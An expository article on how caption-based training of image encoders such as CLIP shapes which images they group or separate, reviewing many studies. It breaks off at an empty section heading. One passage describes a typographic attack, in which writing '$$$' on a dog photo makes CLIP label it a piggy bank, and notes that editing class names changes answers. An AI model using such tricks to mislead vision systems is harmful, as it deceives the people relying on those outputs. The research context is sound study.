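# How language supervision shapes the visual categories of AI models, and the errors and attacks that follow

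## How captions teach a model to sort images

Language supervision means training an image model on the text that accompanies images, instead of on labels from a fixed list. In the older method, people sorted photographs into categories by hand. A model trained on ImageNet, the best-known collection of this kind, could give only the 1,000 answers on its standard list. Captions are not limited to a list, and many photographs on the web already come with a title, a description, or the "alt text" that a page's author adds for readers who cannot see the picture. A model can learn from hundreds of millions of these photographs and their text without anyone labelling them by hand.

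People name what interests them in a caption and leave out the rest, because they aren't writing to teach a machine. They use one word for things that look quite different, and sometimes two words for things that look nearly the same. A model trained on captions can learn some of these groupings. Some of its mistakes then come from how people use words, and someone who knows which words matter can cause mistakes on purpose.

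CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, made the method popular. To build its training set, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, looked for images whose accompanying text contained one of 500,000 queries. The list of queries started from every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia. They collected 400 million image-text pairs, taking at most 20,000 for each query. The list's vocabulary therefore shaped the model before training started, by limiting which images could enter the training set.

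### Two encoders and one loss

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text. You can picture it as an arrow from the centre of a space with several hundred dimensions. Two items count as similar when their arrows point in nearly the same direction.

CLIP has two networks that produce embeddings, one for images and one for text. In a version that much later work uses, the image encoder is a vision transformer. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) describes how it works. The encoder cuts the image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, adds one extra vector (the "class token") and passes them all through a stack of layers in which they exchange information. A last linear map then turns the final value of the class token into the image's embedding. The text encoder does much the same with a sentence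 and takes its output from the marker at the sentence's end. Both encoders produce embeddings in the same space, so we can measure the angle between a photograph's embedding and a sentence's.

Radford and colleagues scale every embedding to length 1. The dot product of two embeddings (the matching numbers multiplied together and the results added up) then equals the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

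At the start of training these angles mean nothing. They come to mean something through the contrastive loss, a number that training tries to make as small as possible. Each training step takes a batch of N image-caption pairs, with N = 32,768 in CLIP's case, and computes the similarity of every image to every caption. Only N of the N² combinations are real pairs. In the notation of this section, the loss is

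$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_i\cdot t_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot t_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{x_j\cdot t_i/\tau}}\right]$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of image i, $t_i$ is the embedding of its caption, and j runs over the batch. The left-hand fraction is the probability the model gives to the correct caption for image i, out of all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability it gives to the correct image for caption i, out of all the images. The minus sign makes the loss small when these probabilities are high.

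The remaining symbol, τ, is the temperature, which controls how much a small difference in similarity counts. The model learns τ along with its other parameters. Suppose the right caption's similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than a wrong one's. At τ = 0.07, CLIP's starting value, the right caption is about twice as probable as the wrong one. At τ = 0.01, the lowest value Radford and colleagues allowed, it is about 148 times as probable.

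Radford and colleagues first tried a more demanding task, training a model to predict the exact words of each caption. That model learned to recognise ImageNet's classes only a third as fast as a simpler baseline that ignored word order. Replacing word prediction with the contrastive loss made the baseline another four times as efficient. The drawback is that the contrastive loss only requires the image encoder to extract enough information to pick the right caption out of the batch.

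Many newer encoders use a variant called SigLIP. *Handwritten Text Recognition Lives in the High-Pixel Variance Subspace* (2026) describes its loss as a separate yes-or-no classification of each image-text pair. CLIP's loss instead compares each image with all the captions in a batch. The following argument about captions applies to both.

### How captions merge and split

If a photograph of a husky and a photograph of a poodle both have the caption "my dog", the text encoder gives both captions the same embedding t. When the two pairs are in the same batch, the model cannot give the husky's own caption a probability above one half, whatever the image encoder does, because the poodle's caption matches it exactly. When the model matches captions to images, any probability that one photograph gains is lost by the other, and the loss is lowest when both are equally close to t. Telling the two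 dogs apart therefore doesn't lower the loss, but moving both images closer to t does. This effect, called merging, makes visually different things more alike in the model.

In splitting, the encoder learns to separate photographs that look almost the same but have different captions, such as a husky captioned "husky" and a wolf captioned "wolf". To match both correctly, it has to place the wolf's embedding closer to $t_{wolf}$ than to $t_{husky}$, and the husky's closer to $t_{husky}$ than to $t_{wolf}$. A single embedding can't satisfy both conditions, so the encoder has to find some difference in the pixels, however slight (snow in the background might be enough), and enlarge it until each image's embedding is closer to that of its own caption.

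A caption-trained encoder can still represent differences between images that captions omit. The gradient of the loss with respect to an image's embedding is always a weighted sum of caption embeddings, so the loss doesn't directly push images apart or together along a direction that no caption uses. If the network happens to pass along a difference in that direction, training can leave it in place.

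Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Multimodal Representations through an Information Bottleneck*, make this point formally: the contrastive loss sets no condition on information that appears only in the images. To test this, they used three collections of images with known properties, such as an object's shape, size, colour and location. In place of captions, they gave the second encoder a list of each image's properties with one left out. A simple classifier then tried to recover the missing property from the image embedding. It removed between 7% and 77% of the uncertainty about that property, depending on the property and the collection. Colour survived well, at 54% and 69% in the two collections that vary it, and location poorly, at 9% to 16%. The results also depended a good deal on the network. A small vision transformer kept even less information about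 location (1% to 3%) and about as much about colour, while deeper networks discarded more of what the list left out.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, seem to show the opposite. They prove that in an idealised version of the training, the embeddings depend only on properties that captions mention and report correctly. In their simulation with ten artificial properties, a small network could predict the mentioned properties from the embeddings almost perfectly and the omitted ones hardly at all, except where an omitted property was correlated with a mentioned one. The set-up probably explains part of the disagreement. The theorem and the simulation give the embedding exactly as many dimensions as there are reliably captioned properties, which leaves no room for anything else, whereas a real encoder has hundreds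 of dimensions and never reaches the ideal minimum of its training loss. The theorem is best read as showing which properties training pushes an encoder to keep or discard, and measurements are needed to find out how far a real encoder does so.

Captions rarely mention some visual concepts. Cai and colleagues counted mentions of 146 such concepts in LAION-400M, a public set of 400 million image-text pairs. The average colour term appeared in 2.16% of captions, and the average term for photo editing effects appeared in 0.0118%. Models trained on that set recognised often-mentioned groups such as animals better than rarely mentioned ones such as emotions, though emotions may also be harder to see.

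### Class names as dividing lines

Once the two encoders share a space, the model can sort images without further training. A user lists the class names, the text encoder turns each name into an embedding, and the image gets the name whose embedding is closest to its own. This method is called zero-shot classification, and the list of names is the label set. CLIP classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly this way, matching a well-known network trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled examples.

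The rule that divides one class from another follows in one step. An image x goes to class A over class B when its similarity to A's name is the larger one, $x\cdot t_A > x\cdot t_B$, which is the same as

$$x\cdot(t_A-t_B)>0$$

The category boundary is the set of images for which this equals zero. It is a flat surface through the centre of the space, and it runs exactly halfway between the two names because both have length 1. The formula includes no photographs of an A or a B. As Radford and colleagues put it, the text encoder generates the weights of a linear classifier, so changing the wording of a name moves the boundary. The classifier has no bias term, so it does not adjust for how common each class is.

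In an invented two-dimensional example, the name "dog" has the embedding (1, 0), "wolf" has (0, 1), and a photograph has (0.8, 0.6). The photograph's similarity to "dog" is 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and its similarity to "wolf" is 0.6, so the model labels it "dog". Adding a third name, "husky", at (0.71, 0.71) changes the label to "husky", because the photograph's similarity to that name is about 0.99.

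| Class name | Embedding | Similarity to the photograph | Answer with two names | Answer with three names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 0.80 | chosen | |
| wolf | (0, 1) | 0.60 | | |
| husky | (0.71, 0.71) | 0.99 | not on the list | chosen |

Adding a new name doesn't change the photograph's embedding or its similarity to "dog". If "dog" points along 0 degrees and "wolf" along 90, the photograph points along about 37. With only those two names, the boundary lies at 45 degrees. The new name covers everything between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees, including the photograph. Half of that range was previously classified as "dog" and half as "wolf".

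The model's confidence offers little protection here. If CLIP's formula turns these similarities into probabilities at τ = 0.01, "dog" starts out with all but about two billionths of the total. After "husky" joins the list, it has about four billionths. Both numbers describe how the photograph compares with the other names on offer, and they carry no information about whether the right name is among them. (Similarities in a real model lie closer together than in this toy example, so its probabilities are usually less extreme.)

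Small changes in wording also matter in practice. Captions are rarely a single word, so Radford and colleagues put each class name into a sentence, such as "A photo of a dog", which raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Averaging the embeddings of 80 such sentences for each class added another 3.5 points. The image encoder was the same throughout. Class names with several meanings, such as "crane", also cause errors.

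They also fitted a linear classifier to labelled examples, using the same image embeddings, instead of having the text encoder generate one from the class names. On most datasets the fitted classifier did better by 10 to 25 percentage points. Since both classifiers have the same form and use the same embeddings, the image encoder had kept the information needed to separate the classes in those cases, but the classifier generated from the class names did not put the boundaries in the right place.

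### From an encoder to a language model that sees

Zero-shot classification can only choose from a list of labels, while a vision-language model (VLM) answers questions about an image in ordinary sentences. Developers usually build one by attaching an image encoder to a language model.

According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, divides an image of 896 × 896 pixels into 4,096 patches and uses a SigLIP encoder to produce a vector for each. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces these to 256 vectors. A linear map, the projector, then converts each vector to the width that the language model uses for words, and the converted vectors go into the prompt among the words of the question. The language model treats image and text as one sequence and predicts the answer a piece at a time. This process doesn't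 use CLIP's text encoder or the boundary formula. Class names appear instead as words in the question or the answer.

*Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most VLMs still use a separately trained encoder. Current encoders are commonly trained on captions. The one in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) was first trained on about 47 billion pairs of images and alt text with SigLIP's loss. DeepSeek then attached it to a small language model, trained the two on captions, charts and images of text, and kept only the encoder for the large language model. The encoder in *GLM-5V-Turbo* (2026) first learned to imitate two existing encoders, SigLIP 2, which had learned from captions, and DINOv3, which had learned from images alone. It then went through contrastive training on 8 billion image-text pairs in Chinese and English.

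Other developers have dropped this stage. Kimi K3, a large open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has an image encoder that started from random weights and learned together with the language model, according to the model card *MoonViT V2*. The encoder's predecessor started from SigLIP. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists image encoders for every size of the model except the 12-billion-parameter one, which feeds image patches straight into the language model. But Brown and colleagues note that Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling without an encoder and then gave its successor one.

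Dropping CLIP-style training does not remove language supervision. Brown and colleagues trained every variant from scratch on the same data, with a loss computed only on the text. The image patches come before the text and affect the loss only by making its words easier to predict. An encoder trained this way is, if anything, more dependent on words than CLIP's, although the words can include answers to detailed questions as well as captions.

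The study's results suggest that the timing of the encoder's training matters less than one might expect. With the same total compute, an encoder that learned together with the language model did as well on visual questions as encoders trained separately beforehand. Whether that earlier training used captions or images alone made little difference. Giving a caption-trained encoder more separate training raised its ImageNet accuracy from 80.4% to 84.4% but did not improve the finished VLM's answers. All of the encoders in these comparisons then continued to learn from text inside the VLM, so the study provides little evidence about how an encoder without any language supervision would perform. The largest language model tested had 6.4 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest current ones.

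There is also evidence that an encoder is more useful to a language model when it already groups images the way language groups their descriptions. In *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) built 210 small VLMs from 70 encoders and three language models, keeping each encoder fixed. For each combination, they checked whether images that are neighbours in the encoder have captions that are neighbours in the language model. The more these neighbourhoods overlapped, the better the VLM tended to perform, with rank correlations of 0.82 to 0.90. The accuracy of a simple classifier using the encoder's output was a much weaker predictor, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.59. Because the tests use words for both questions and answers, they favour an encoder whose categories match the vocabulary, and they don't penalise it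 for missing visual differences that the questions don't cover.

### Three places where words act

A word can change what these systems report at the image encoder, in the class names, or in the language model.

Captions shape the image encoder during training, and rewording the question later does not undo their effect. Text inside a picture also affects the encoder. CLIP learned to read to some extent, and OpenAI found in 2021 that one unit in its image encoder responded both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$". Adding that string to a picture of a dog was enough to make the model classify the dog as a piggy bank. Researchers can test what information the encoder has kept by fitting a classifier to its output instead of using category names, as in the comparison with labelled examples above.

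Class names take effect when someone uses the model. Anyone who can edit the label set can change the answer for an image without changing the image or the encoder, as in the "husky" example, and can undo the change just as easily.

The language model also draws on what it learned from text without pictures. It may answer "yellow" even when the encoder has accurately represented a green banana, because people usually describe bananas as yellow in text. This makes a VLM's wrong answers hard to trace without examining the model's internals. The encoder may have lost the colour, or the language model may have received it but answered with the more common word.

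## Whether captions change what the image encoder tells apart

Under the contrastive loss, captions should pull some images together in an encoder and push others apart, but how much this happens in practice has to be tested. Psychologists asked a similar question about people long before CLIP: if one language has two words for a range of colours and another has one, do speakers of the two languages see those colours differently?

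*Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model* (Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues, 2018) defines categorical perception as seeing larger differences between categories, smaller differences within a category, or both. For example, suppose three shades are equally spaced in wavelength, and people call the first two green and the third blue. Someone with categorical perception sees a larger difference between the second and third shades than between the first and second.

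*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) lists three signs of categorical perception that experimenters look for. People's naming switches abruptly at the boundary, they distinguish pairs that straddle it better than their naming alone would predict, and the distance between those pairs is larger than between equally spaced pairs on one side. CLIP's zero-shot classification switches its answer at a boundary whatever the image embeddings look like, so the first sign proves very little for CLIP, and the evidence has to come from the embeddings themselves.

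Thériault and colleagues measure the effect by comparing distances before and after a network learns a pair of categories, A and B:

$$S_{between}=D_{AB}^{after}-D_{AB}^{before}$$

$$S_{within}=\frac{(D_A^{after}+D_B^{after})-(D_A^{before}+D_B^{before})}{2}$$

$D_{AB}$ is the average distance between a member of A and a member of B, while $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the average distances within each category. Separation increases $D_{AB}$, and compression decreases $D_A$ and $D_B$. All distances can also grow or shrink together, which would not count as categorical perception. In *Neural correlates of learned categorical perception of visual stimuli with local features*, Pérez-Gay, Sicotte and colleagues (2025) therefore subtract the change within categories from the change between them.

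### What words do to people's vision

Russian has no single word for blue, so its speakers have to choose between *goluboy* (light blue) and *siniy* (dark blue). *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) reviews a 2007 experiment in which Winawer and colleagues found that Russian speakers told two blues apart faster when the shades fell on opposite sides of this boundary than when both fell on the same side. The advantage disappeared when they did a verbal task at the same time, but not when they did a spatial task.

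The effect of the verbal task makes the result harder to apply to CLIP. If occupying someone's verbal system removes the advantage, words are probably acting while the person compares the colours rather than permanently changing how they see blue. Gary Lupyan's experiments on labels support this interpretation. Hearing an object's name can make people aware of a picture of it that experimenters have hidden by flashing patterns at the other eye. Saying a target's name aloud speeds up the search for it, but slows the search when the name fits the target badly. Lupyan argues that labels temporarily bias perception from the top down.

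Captions affect CLIP's image encoder only during training. The Russian experiment is therefore more like editing a label set, or asking a VLM a question, than like anything that happens inside an image encoder.

Some of the human findings have also failed to replicate. In 2006 Gilbert and colleagues reported that the colour effect was stronger in the right visual field, which feeds the brain's left hemisphere, where most people process language. Xie and Alanwar cite ten later versions of the experiment, with 230 observers in total, that found category effects in both fields and no difference between them. Another study found no category effect at the boundary between green and blue. Xie and Alanwar rely on Winawer's result and drop the claim about hemispheres.

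Experiments that teach people new categories come closer to what happens when a model is trained. Pérez-Gay and colleagues asked 96 people to sort line drawings of fish into "Kailfish" and "Limfish" and told them after each attempt whether they were right. Before and after the task, participants rated how different pairs of fish looked. About 40% worked out the rule. Afterwards, these learners rated fish from different categories as more different and fish from the same category as more alike. The others, who had seen just as many fish, did not. The learners also showed a stronger electrical response over the brain's visual areas only 80 to 140 milliseconds after a fish appeared, and its size correlated with how well they sorted.

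Sceptics argue that learning a category changes where people direct their attention, or how they judge what they have seen, but not vision itself. A response this early makes a change in judgement less likely, but attention can act that early too. The learners were also not a random sample, and people who notice fins may differ from people who don't in ways that affect the ratings.

### Any label can warp a network

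Thériault and colleagues reproduced the effect in a small neural network with nothing resembling language. Each input was a string of N values, each +1 or −1. The values in k positions depended on the category, and the rest were random. The network first learned to reconstruct its inputs with no information about categories. It then learned to classify them until it reached 99% accuracy, and the distances between its internal representations of the inputs warped.

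For example, if N = 10 and k = 2, two inputs from different categories differ in both relevant positions and, on average, in half of the eight irrelevant ones. Each differing position adds 2² = 4 to the squared distance, so the average is 8 + 16 = 24. Two inputs from the same category differ only in irrelevant positions, so their average is 16. If training halves the weight of the irrelevant positions, their contribution falls from 16 to 4, and the averages become 12 between categories and 4 within them. Both distances shrink, but their ratio doubles from 1.5 to 3.

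The real network behaved much like this. Warping generally increased as the number of relevant features fell, because there was more irrelevant variation to suppress. With very few relevant features, the whole space shrank so much that absolute separation weakened again.

This makes it hard to credit language specifically. The two "names" in this experiment were just two possible outputs, and any training signal that sorts inputs into groups, including ImageNet's list of 1,000 classes, should have a similar effect. Warped embeddings in CLIP would therefore not show that captions did something other labels couldn't. Captions might still differ from other labels in where they put the boundaries between groups.

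There is some evidence that descriptions change a model's internal representations more than classification does. *Mutual Influence Between Language and Perception in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Ohmer, Marino and colleagues, 2021) recounts an earlier simulation by Cangelosi and Harnad, in which some agents learned categories only by interacting with their world, while others could also learn from symbolic descriptions. Interaction warped the agents' internal distances, and descriptions warped them further. However, the second group had extra supervised training, so the additional warping may have come from the amount of training rather than the words.

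In an experiment by Ohmer and colleagues, two networks played a guessing game with pictures of 64 objects that varied in colour, size and shape. The sender described an object in a three-symbol message, and the receiver had to pick that object out of three pictures. Both networks had already learned to classify the objects, and ordinary training had left them much more sensitive to colour than to shape. When a receiver with this colour bias learned the language of a sender that mostly described shape, its visual representations shifted towards shape and became more alike for objects that shared a message.

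The shift also appeared in a control experiment where the networks stopped practising classification during the game, so the messages alone could cause it. When the networks kept practising classification, the game also brought their similarities closer to the objects' true ones (the correlation rose from about 0.44 to between 0.52 and 0.57, depending on the set-up). This improvement vanished without classification, because the networks kept only the information needed for the messages. Ohmer and colleagues expect their model to overestimate the influence of language on people, whose vision has many other uses. CLIP's image encoder is more like their networks, since its only task was matching images with captions.

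### Brain scans and stroke patients

In *Language modulates vision*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared three image encoders with the human brain. The encoders had the same architecture but increasing amounts of language in their training: MoCo learned from images alone, a ResNet-50 from category labels, and CLIP from captions. For each encoder, they computed how differently it represented every pair of objects in a set. They then checked how well these differences matched the differences in people's brain activity for the same pairs, in the object-recognition region on the underside of the brain.

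The brain scans came from four groups: 26 hearing people who named pictures aloud, 32 deaf people who named them in sign language, 33 people who answered questions about the colours of fruit and vegetables, and three people who looked at photographs of 720 kinds of object. In all four, CLIP accounted for some of the pattern that ResNet and MoCo did not account for, especially on the left side of the brain. CLIP also came closest to people's ratings of which objects are alike, followed by ResNet and then MoCo.

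CLIP also learned from a far larger and more varied set of images, so this doesn't isolate the effect of language. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem and cite a 2023 study by Wang and colleagues, which trained a CLIP-style encoder and an image-only one on the same data. CLIP's advantage shrank, and what remained was mostly in areas that respond to bodies and faces.

The second half of the study is harder to explain by training data because it used the same encoders for every person. Chen and colleagues scanned 33 stroke patients and measured how intact the nerve fibres were between the object-recognition region and six language areas. The more intact the connection to one of these, the left angular gyrus, the better CLIP's distinctive contribution matched the patient's brain activity (a correlation of 0.41) and the worse MoCo's did (−0.50). The matching connection on the right side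 showed no such relationship. The sample is small, though, and only one of the six areas showed the effect. The result also suggests that language affects people's vision through a working connection, or that the brain reorganises after losing one, whereas CLIP has no such connection.

### Images that CLIP places almost on top of each other

The best-known evidence of harmful merging comes from Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?* They searched two large image collections for pairs of pictures whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 in CLIP's embeddings but below 0.6 in DINOv2's. DINOv2 is an encoder that learned from images alone. They called these CLIP-blind pairs. In one pair, the dog faces left in one picture and right in the other.

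Tong and colleagues wrote 300 questions about the visible differences in 150 image pairs, and gave a model credit for a pair only if it answered both questions correctly. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. Among the VLMs of late 2023, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-4V trailed people by more than 50 percentage points.

"Eyes Wide Shut?" sorted the visual differences that CLIP tends to miss into nine kinds, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and tested whether CLIP-style models could match two pictures with their two descriptions. OpenAI's CLIP got 19.3% of these pairs right, and the best model tested, with more than twice as many parameters, got 39.3%. Larger models and more data helped mainly with colour and with the state an object was in. VLMs that used CLIP as their encoder tended to do poorly on the same kinds of difference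 as CLIP, and for two of them the correlation with CLIP's scores was above 0.7.

This fits the merging argument, since someone who captions a photograph of a dog rarely mentions which way it is facing. But *un²CLIP* (2025) points out that the search was biased, because it selected pairs on which CLIP did badly and DINOv2 did well. This excluded any pair that DINOv2 merges and CLIP keeps apart. The two encoders also learned from different images, so we can't tell from the pairs whether captions caused the merging.

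In *Data or Language Supervision*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP and a DINO (DINOv2's predecessor) on the same 10 million images and found that each grouped some pairs of images that the other told apart. Their CLIP grouped pictures of the same type of object, or with the same writing in them, even when the style differed. Their DINO grouped pictures with similar colours and styles and was less sensitive than CLIP to changes in orientation, so an encoder trained without captions can also have blind spots.

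Two image embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are about 18 degrees apart, so an encoder called "blind" to the difference between two images may still record a consistent difference that another network could use. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5, a VLM whose CLIP encoder stayed frozen throughout training, did far better than CLIP itself on many difficult visual tests. LLaVA can use the question to pick out the patches of the image that matter, whereas CLIP compares a text only with a single embedding of the whole image. Giving CLIP a stronger text encoder did not close the gap.

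Even CLIP's single image embedding can contain information that CLIP doesn't use when matching images to captions. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained linear classifiers, using only these embeddings, to detect an odd one out in scenes of coloured shapes, such as a red sphere among objects that were either red or spherical but never both. The classifiers were more than 80% accurate with as many as 35 objects in the scene. CLIP is still poor at matching captions to images when the task depends on which colour belongs to which shape, so in this case much of the failure happens after the image encoder has produced the embedding.

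Attempts to repair the encoder have had modest results. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) adjusted three versions of CLIP so that their embeddings agreed better with DINOv2's. Accuracy on the matching test rose by 2 to 3 percentage points, in one case from 12.6% to 15.6%, a small gain on a test built from differences that DINOv2 detects. Tong and colleagues blended DINOv2's output with CLIP's inside a VLM. Increasing DINOv2's share improved the VLM's answers about blind pairs, up to a share of about 75%, but made it worse at following instructions. Placing the two encoders' outputs side by side avoided most of that decline.

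### Comparisons that hold the images fixed

To isolate the effect of captions, an experimenter has to train encoders on the same images with and without captions, and keep everything else the same. Santurkar, Dubois and colleagues (2022) came close in *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* by comparing CLIP with SimCLR, an image-only method with almost the same loss. SimCLR makes two altered copies of each image, by cropping, flipping, blurring or recolouring it, and learns to match them, whereas CLIP learns to match each image to its caption.

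Image-only training is not a neutral baseline, because it also teaches a model to treat some different images as the same. Flipping images teaches SimCLR to ignore which way a dog is facing, and recolouring them teaches it to ignore some differences in hue. A caption teaches CLIP to ignore whatever its writer left out. The engineer who chooses the alterations decides which images SimCLR merges, while millions of caption writers decide this for CLIP.

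Santurkar and colleagues trained CLIP and SimCLR with the same network, images and image alterations. They then froze the encoders and fitted linear classifiers to them for a dozen other recognition tasks. After training on about 120,000 photographs from COCO, whose captions follow strict instructions to describe the important parts of a scene, CLIP averaged 57.5% on these tasks and SimCLR 56.0%. CLIP's average rose to 61.3% when each training step used a caption picked at random from the five available for each photograph.

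When trained on 100,000 images with alt text from the web, or with titles from the photo site Flickr, CLIP did worse than an encoder trained on images alone. It did better only above about 200,000 images with alt text, or 500,000 with Flickr titles. Flickr titles often add something the picture doesn't show, which makes them poor descriptions of it. When Santurkar and colleagues replaced the web captions with descriptions from a captioning model, CLIP did as well as it had on COCO.

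In their most direct test of wording, they trained CLIP with the same COCO images, network and loss, and varied only the captions, which they generated from COCO's lists of the objects in each photograph. Captions that named every object, always by the same word, led to an average accuracy of 59.2%. Leaving out some of the objects lowered it to 57.7%, and also switching between different words for the same object lowered it to 56.6%. Drawing a fresh caption at each step brought this last version back up to 58.9%. Since only the captions varied, they must have caused these differences. The effect is small, and average accuracy doesn't show which images moved closer together.

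Liu and colleagues' two encoders also show that captions help in telling apart car models and bird species. CLIP, which learned from captions, and DINO, which did not, had the same architecture and trained for the same number of passes over the data. With a linear classifier on their output, they reached nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, 65.8% for CLIP and 66.4% for DINO. But CLIP scored 74.7% on car models, compared with 54.1% for DINO, and 52.3% on bird species, compared with 43.0%.

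This is what splitting predicts if people who post pictures of cars and birds tend to name the model or the species. Flowers are an exception, as CLIP scored 78.7% and DINO scored 80.7%. When Liu and colleagues built a VLM around each encoder, the CLIP version scored 47.5% on questions about text in images and the DINO version scored 40.0%. The two were within half a point of each other on general questions, on reasoning, and on documents and charts.

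Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, compared training an image encoder with captions and with species names. They took an encoder pretrained on ImageNet and trained two copies on the same photographs of 200 bird species. The first copy learned to name the species, while the second learned to help a language model write captions such as "this bird has a red crown and a black beak", which described the bird without naming its species or mentioning the background. Both copies then learned to classify species and reached similar accuracy (85.7% for the first and 84.7% for the second).

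The two copies differed in which parts of a photograph they relied on. According to one method for tracing this, the background received 68.5% of the weight in the copy trained on species names and 61.4% in the copy trained on captions, which also gave more weight to parts such as the beak and wings. The captions did not describe the background, but that may not explain the drop, because the background's share also fell, from 52.8% to 47.9%, with photographs of cats and dogs whose captions described the surroundings. Having several descriptions of each image, or a richer task than choosing a species, may matter more than what the captions leave out. Methods of this kind are only a rough guide to what a network uses.

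### When language-free training catches up

At a much larger scale, captions seem to matter less. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained CLIP encoders on 2 billion image-text pairs and others with DINOv2's method on the same images without the text. The encoders had between 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They connected each encoder to the same language model and tested the resulting VLM on 16 sets of visual questions. They kept the encoders frozen, so the VLM's training on text could not change them.

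CLIP hardly improved beyond 3 billion parameters, while the language-free encoders kept improving and overtook its average score at 5 billion. They did better than CLIP on questions that depend on visual detail. CLIP stayed ahead for longer on questions about charts and written text, but the largest language-free encoder caught up after training on 8 billion images.

This contradicts one of Santurkar and colleagues' conclusions, that a caption can be worth more than any number of additional images. In their experiments SimCLR did stop improving as they added images, but they used a small network and no more than 2 million images. The choice of images also mattered a great deal in Fan and colleagues' study. Language-free encoders trained only on ImageNet did worse and did not improve with size, and training on a larger share of images containing writing especially helped with questions about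 charts and text.

The encoders' different strengths suggest that they group images differently, despite their equal scores. A language model may be able to reach the same answer from differently organised inputs. Language also had an indirect role in the language-free training, because Fan and colleagues took their images from MetaCLIP, an open reconstruction of CLIP's data that selects images by their accompanying text.

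The studies vary a good deal in how far they isolate captions:

| Comparison | What stayed the same | What differed besides captions | Isolates captions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues: CLIP, ResNet, MoCo | Architecture | Training images and method | No |
| Tong and colleagues: CLIP, DINOv2 | Approximate size of the encoder | Training images and method | No |
| Kibria and Lafond: captions, species names | Images, encoder, starting weights | Training task, amount of supervision per image | Partly |
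| Liu and colleagues: CLIP, DINO | Images, encoder, passes over the data | Training method | Mostly |
| Fan and colleagues: CLIP, DINOv2's method | Images, range of encoder sizes | Training method | Mostly |
| Santurkar and colleagues: CLIP, SimCLR | Images, image encoder, alterations, type of loss | Second encoder, number of wrong answers per batch | Nearly |
| Santurkar and colleagues: different captions | Everything except the text | Nothing | Yes, for wording |

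None of these experiments measures categorical perception in the strict sense. A strict test would train two encoders on the same images with the same method, but with captions that draw a boundary in different places, as Russian and English do for blue. An experimenter could then check whether equally spaced pairs of images had moved apart when they fell on opposite sides of each boundary. Most of these tests instead score an encoder's accuracy on categories that people have already named, which is an indirect substitute.

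### Words inside the pictures

An encoder trained without captions can still learn about words, because photographs contain signs, packaging and screenshots. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested this by writing words onto 96 photographs. For each one, they made a control image with a scrambled patch in place of the letters and subtracted its embedding from that of the image with the word. Averaging these differences gave each word a direction in the encoder's embedding space.

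In the two largest versions of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, the capital was among the ten words nearest the country's name for 60% of countries, out of 1,560 candidate words. The rate was 55% for a CLIP encoder and almost zero for DINOv2. Rates for synonyms were lower, at 6% and 10% for the two DINOv3 encoders and 20% for CLIP. In one of the DINOv3 encoders, written words also often matched pictures of what they name. Gjølbye and colleagues compared the directions for 200 written class names with the average directions for photographs of 1,000 classes, and the closest match was the correct class for more than half of the names.

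Gjølbye and colleagues could not establish where DINOv3's knowledge of language came from. Its training images are mostly public Instagram posts, so it may have learned from words that appear next to the things they name, or from several words appearing together in one picture. Size alone doesn't explain it, because the billion-parameter encoder from Fan and colleagues' study showed no sign of such knowledge. Gjølbye and colleagues did not test the 5-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of that encoder, which overtook CLIP, so those may have learned some language from their images too.

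## Neurons that join a picture, a word and unrelated things

Distances between embeddings show which images an encoder treats as alike, but not what in the network causes this. To find out, researchers study neurons, the individual units whose activity varies from image to image. CLIP's image encoder has thousands of them, and some respond to odd combinations, such as one that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$".

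A multimodal neuron responds to a concept in photographs, in drawings and as a written word. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. A conjoined neuron is a polysemantic neuron whose concepts share a superficial link, such as similar spelling. These labels are easy to confuse because one neuron can fit all three. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes two neurons in VLMs that respond to both parts of an image and words in the text, so both are multimodal in a slightly broader sense. One responds to airplanes and airports, arguably a single topic, while the other responds to donuts and carrots, which makes it polysemantic as well.

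The labels matter when deciding how much to attribute to captions. A neuron can't be multimodal unless the network's training data included words in some form, but polysemantic neurons also occur in networks trained without captions. Conjoined neurons would be the best evidence that coincidences of spelling affect what an image encoder represents as similar, but the evidence that they exist is weak.

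### The Spider-Man neuron

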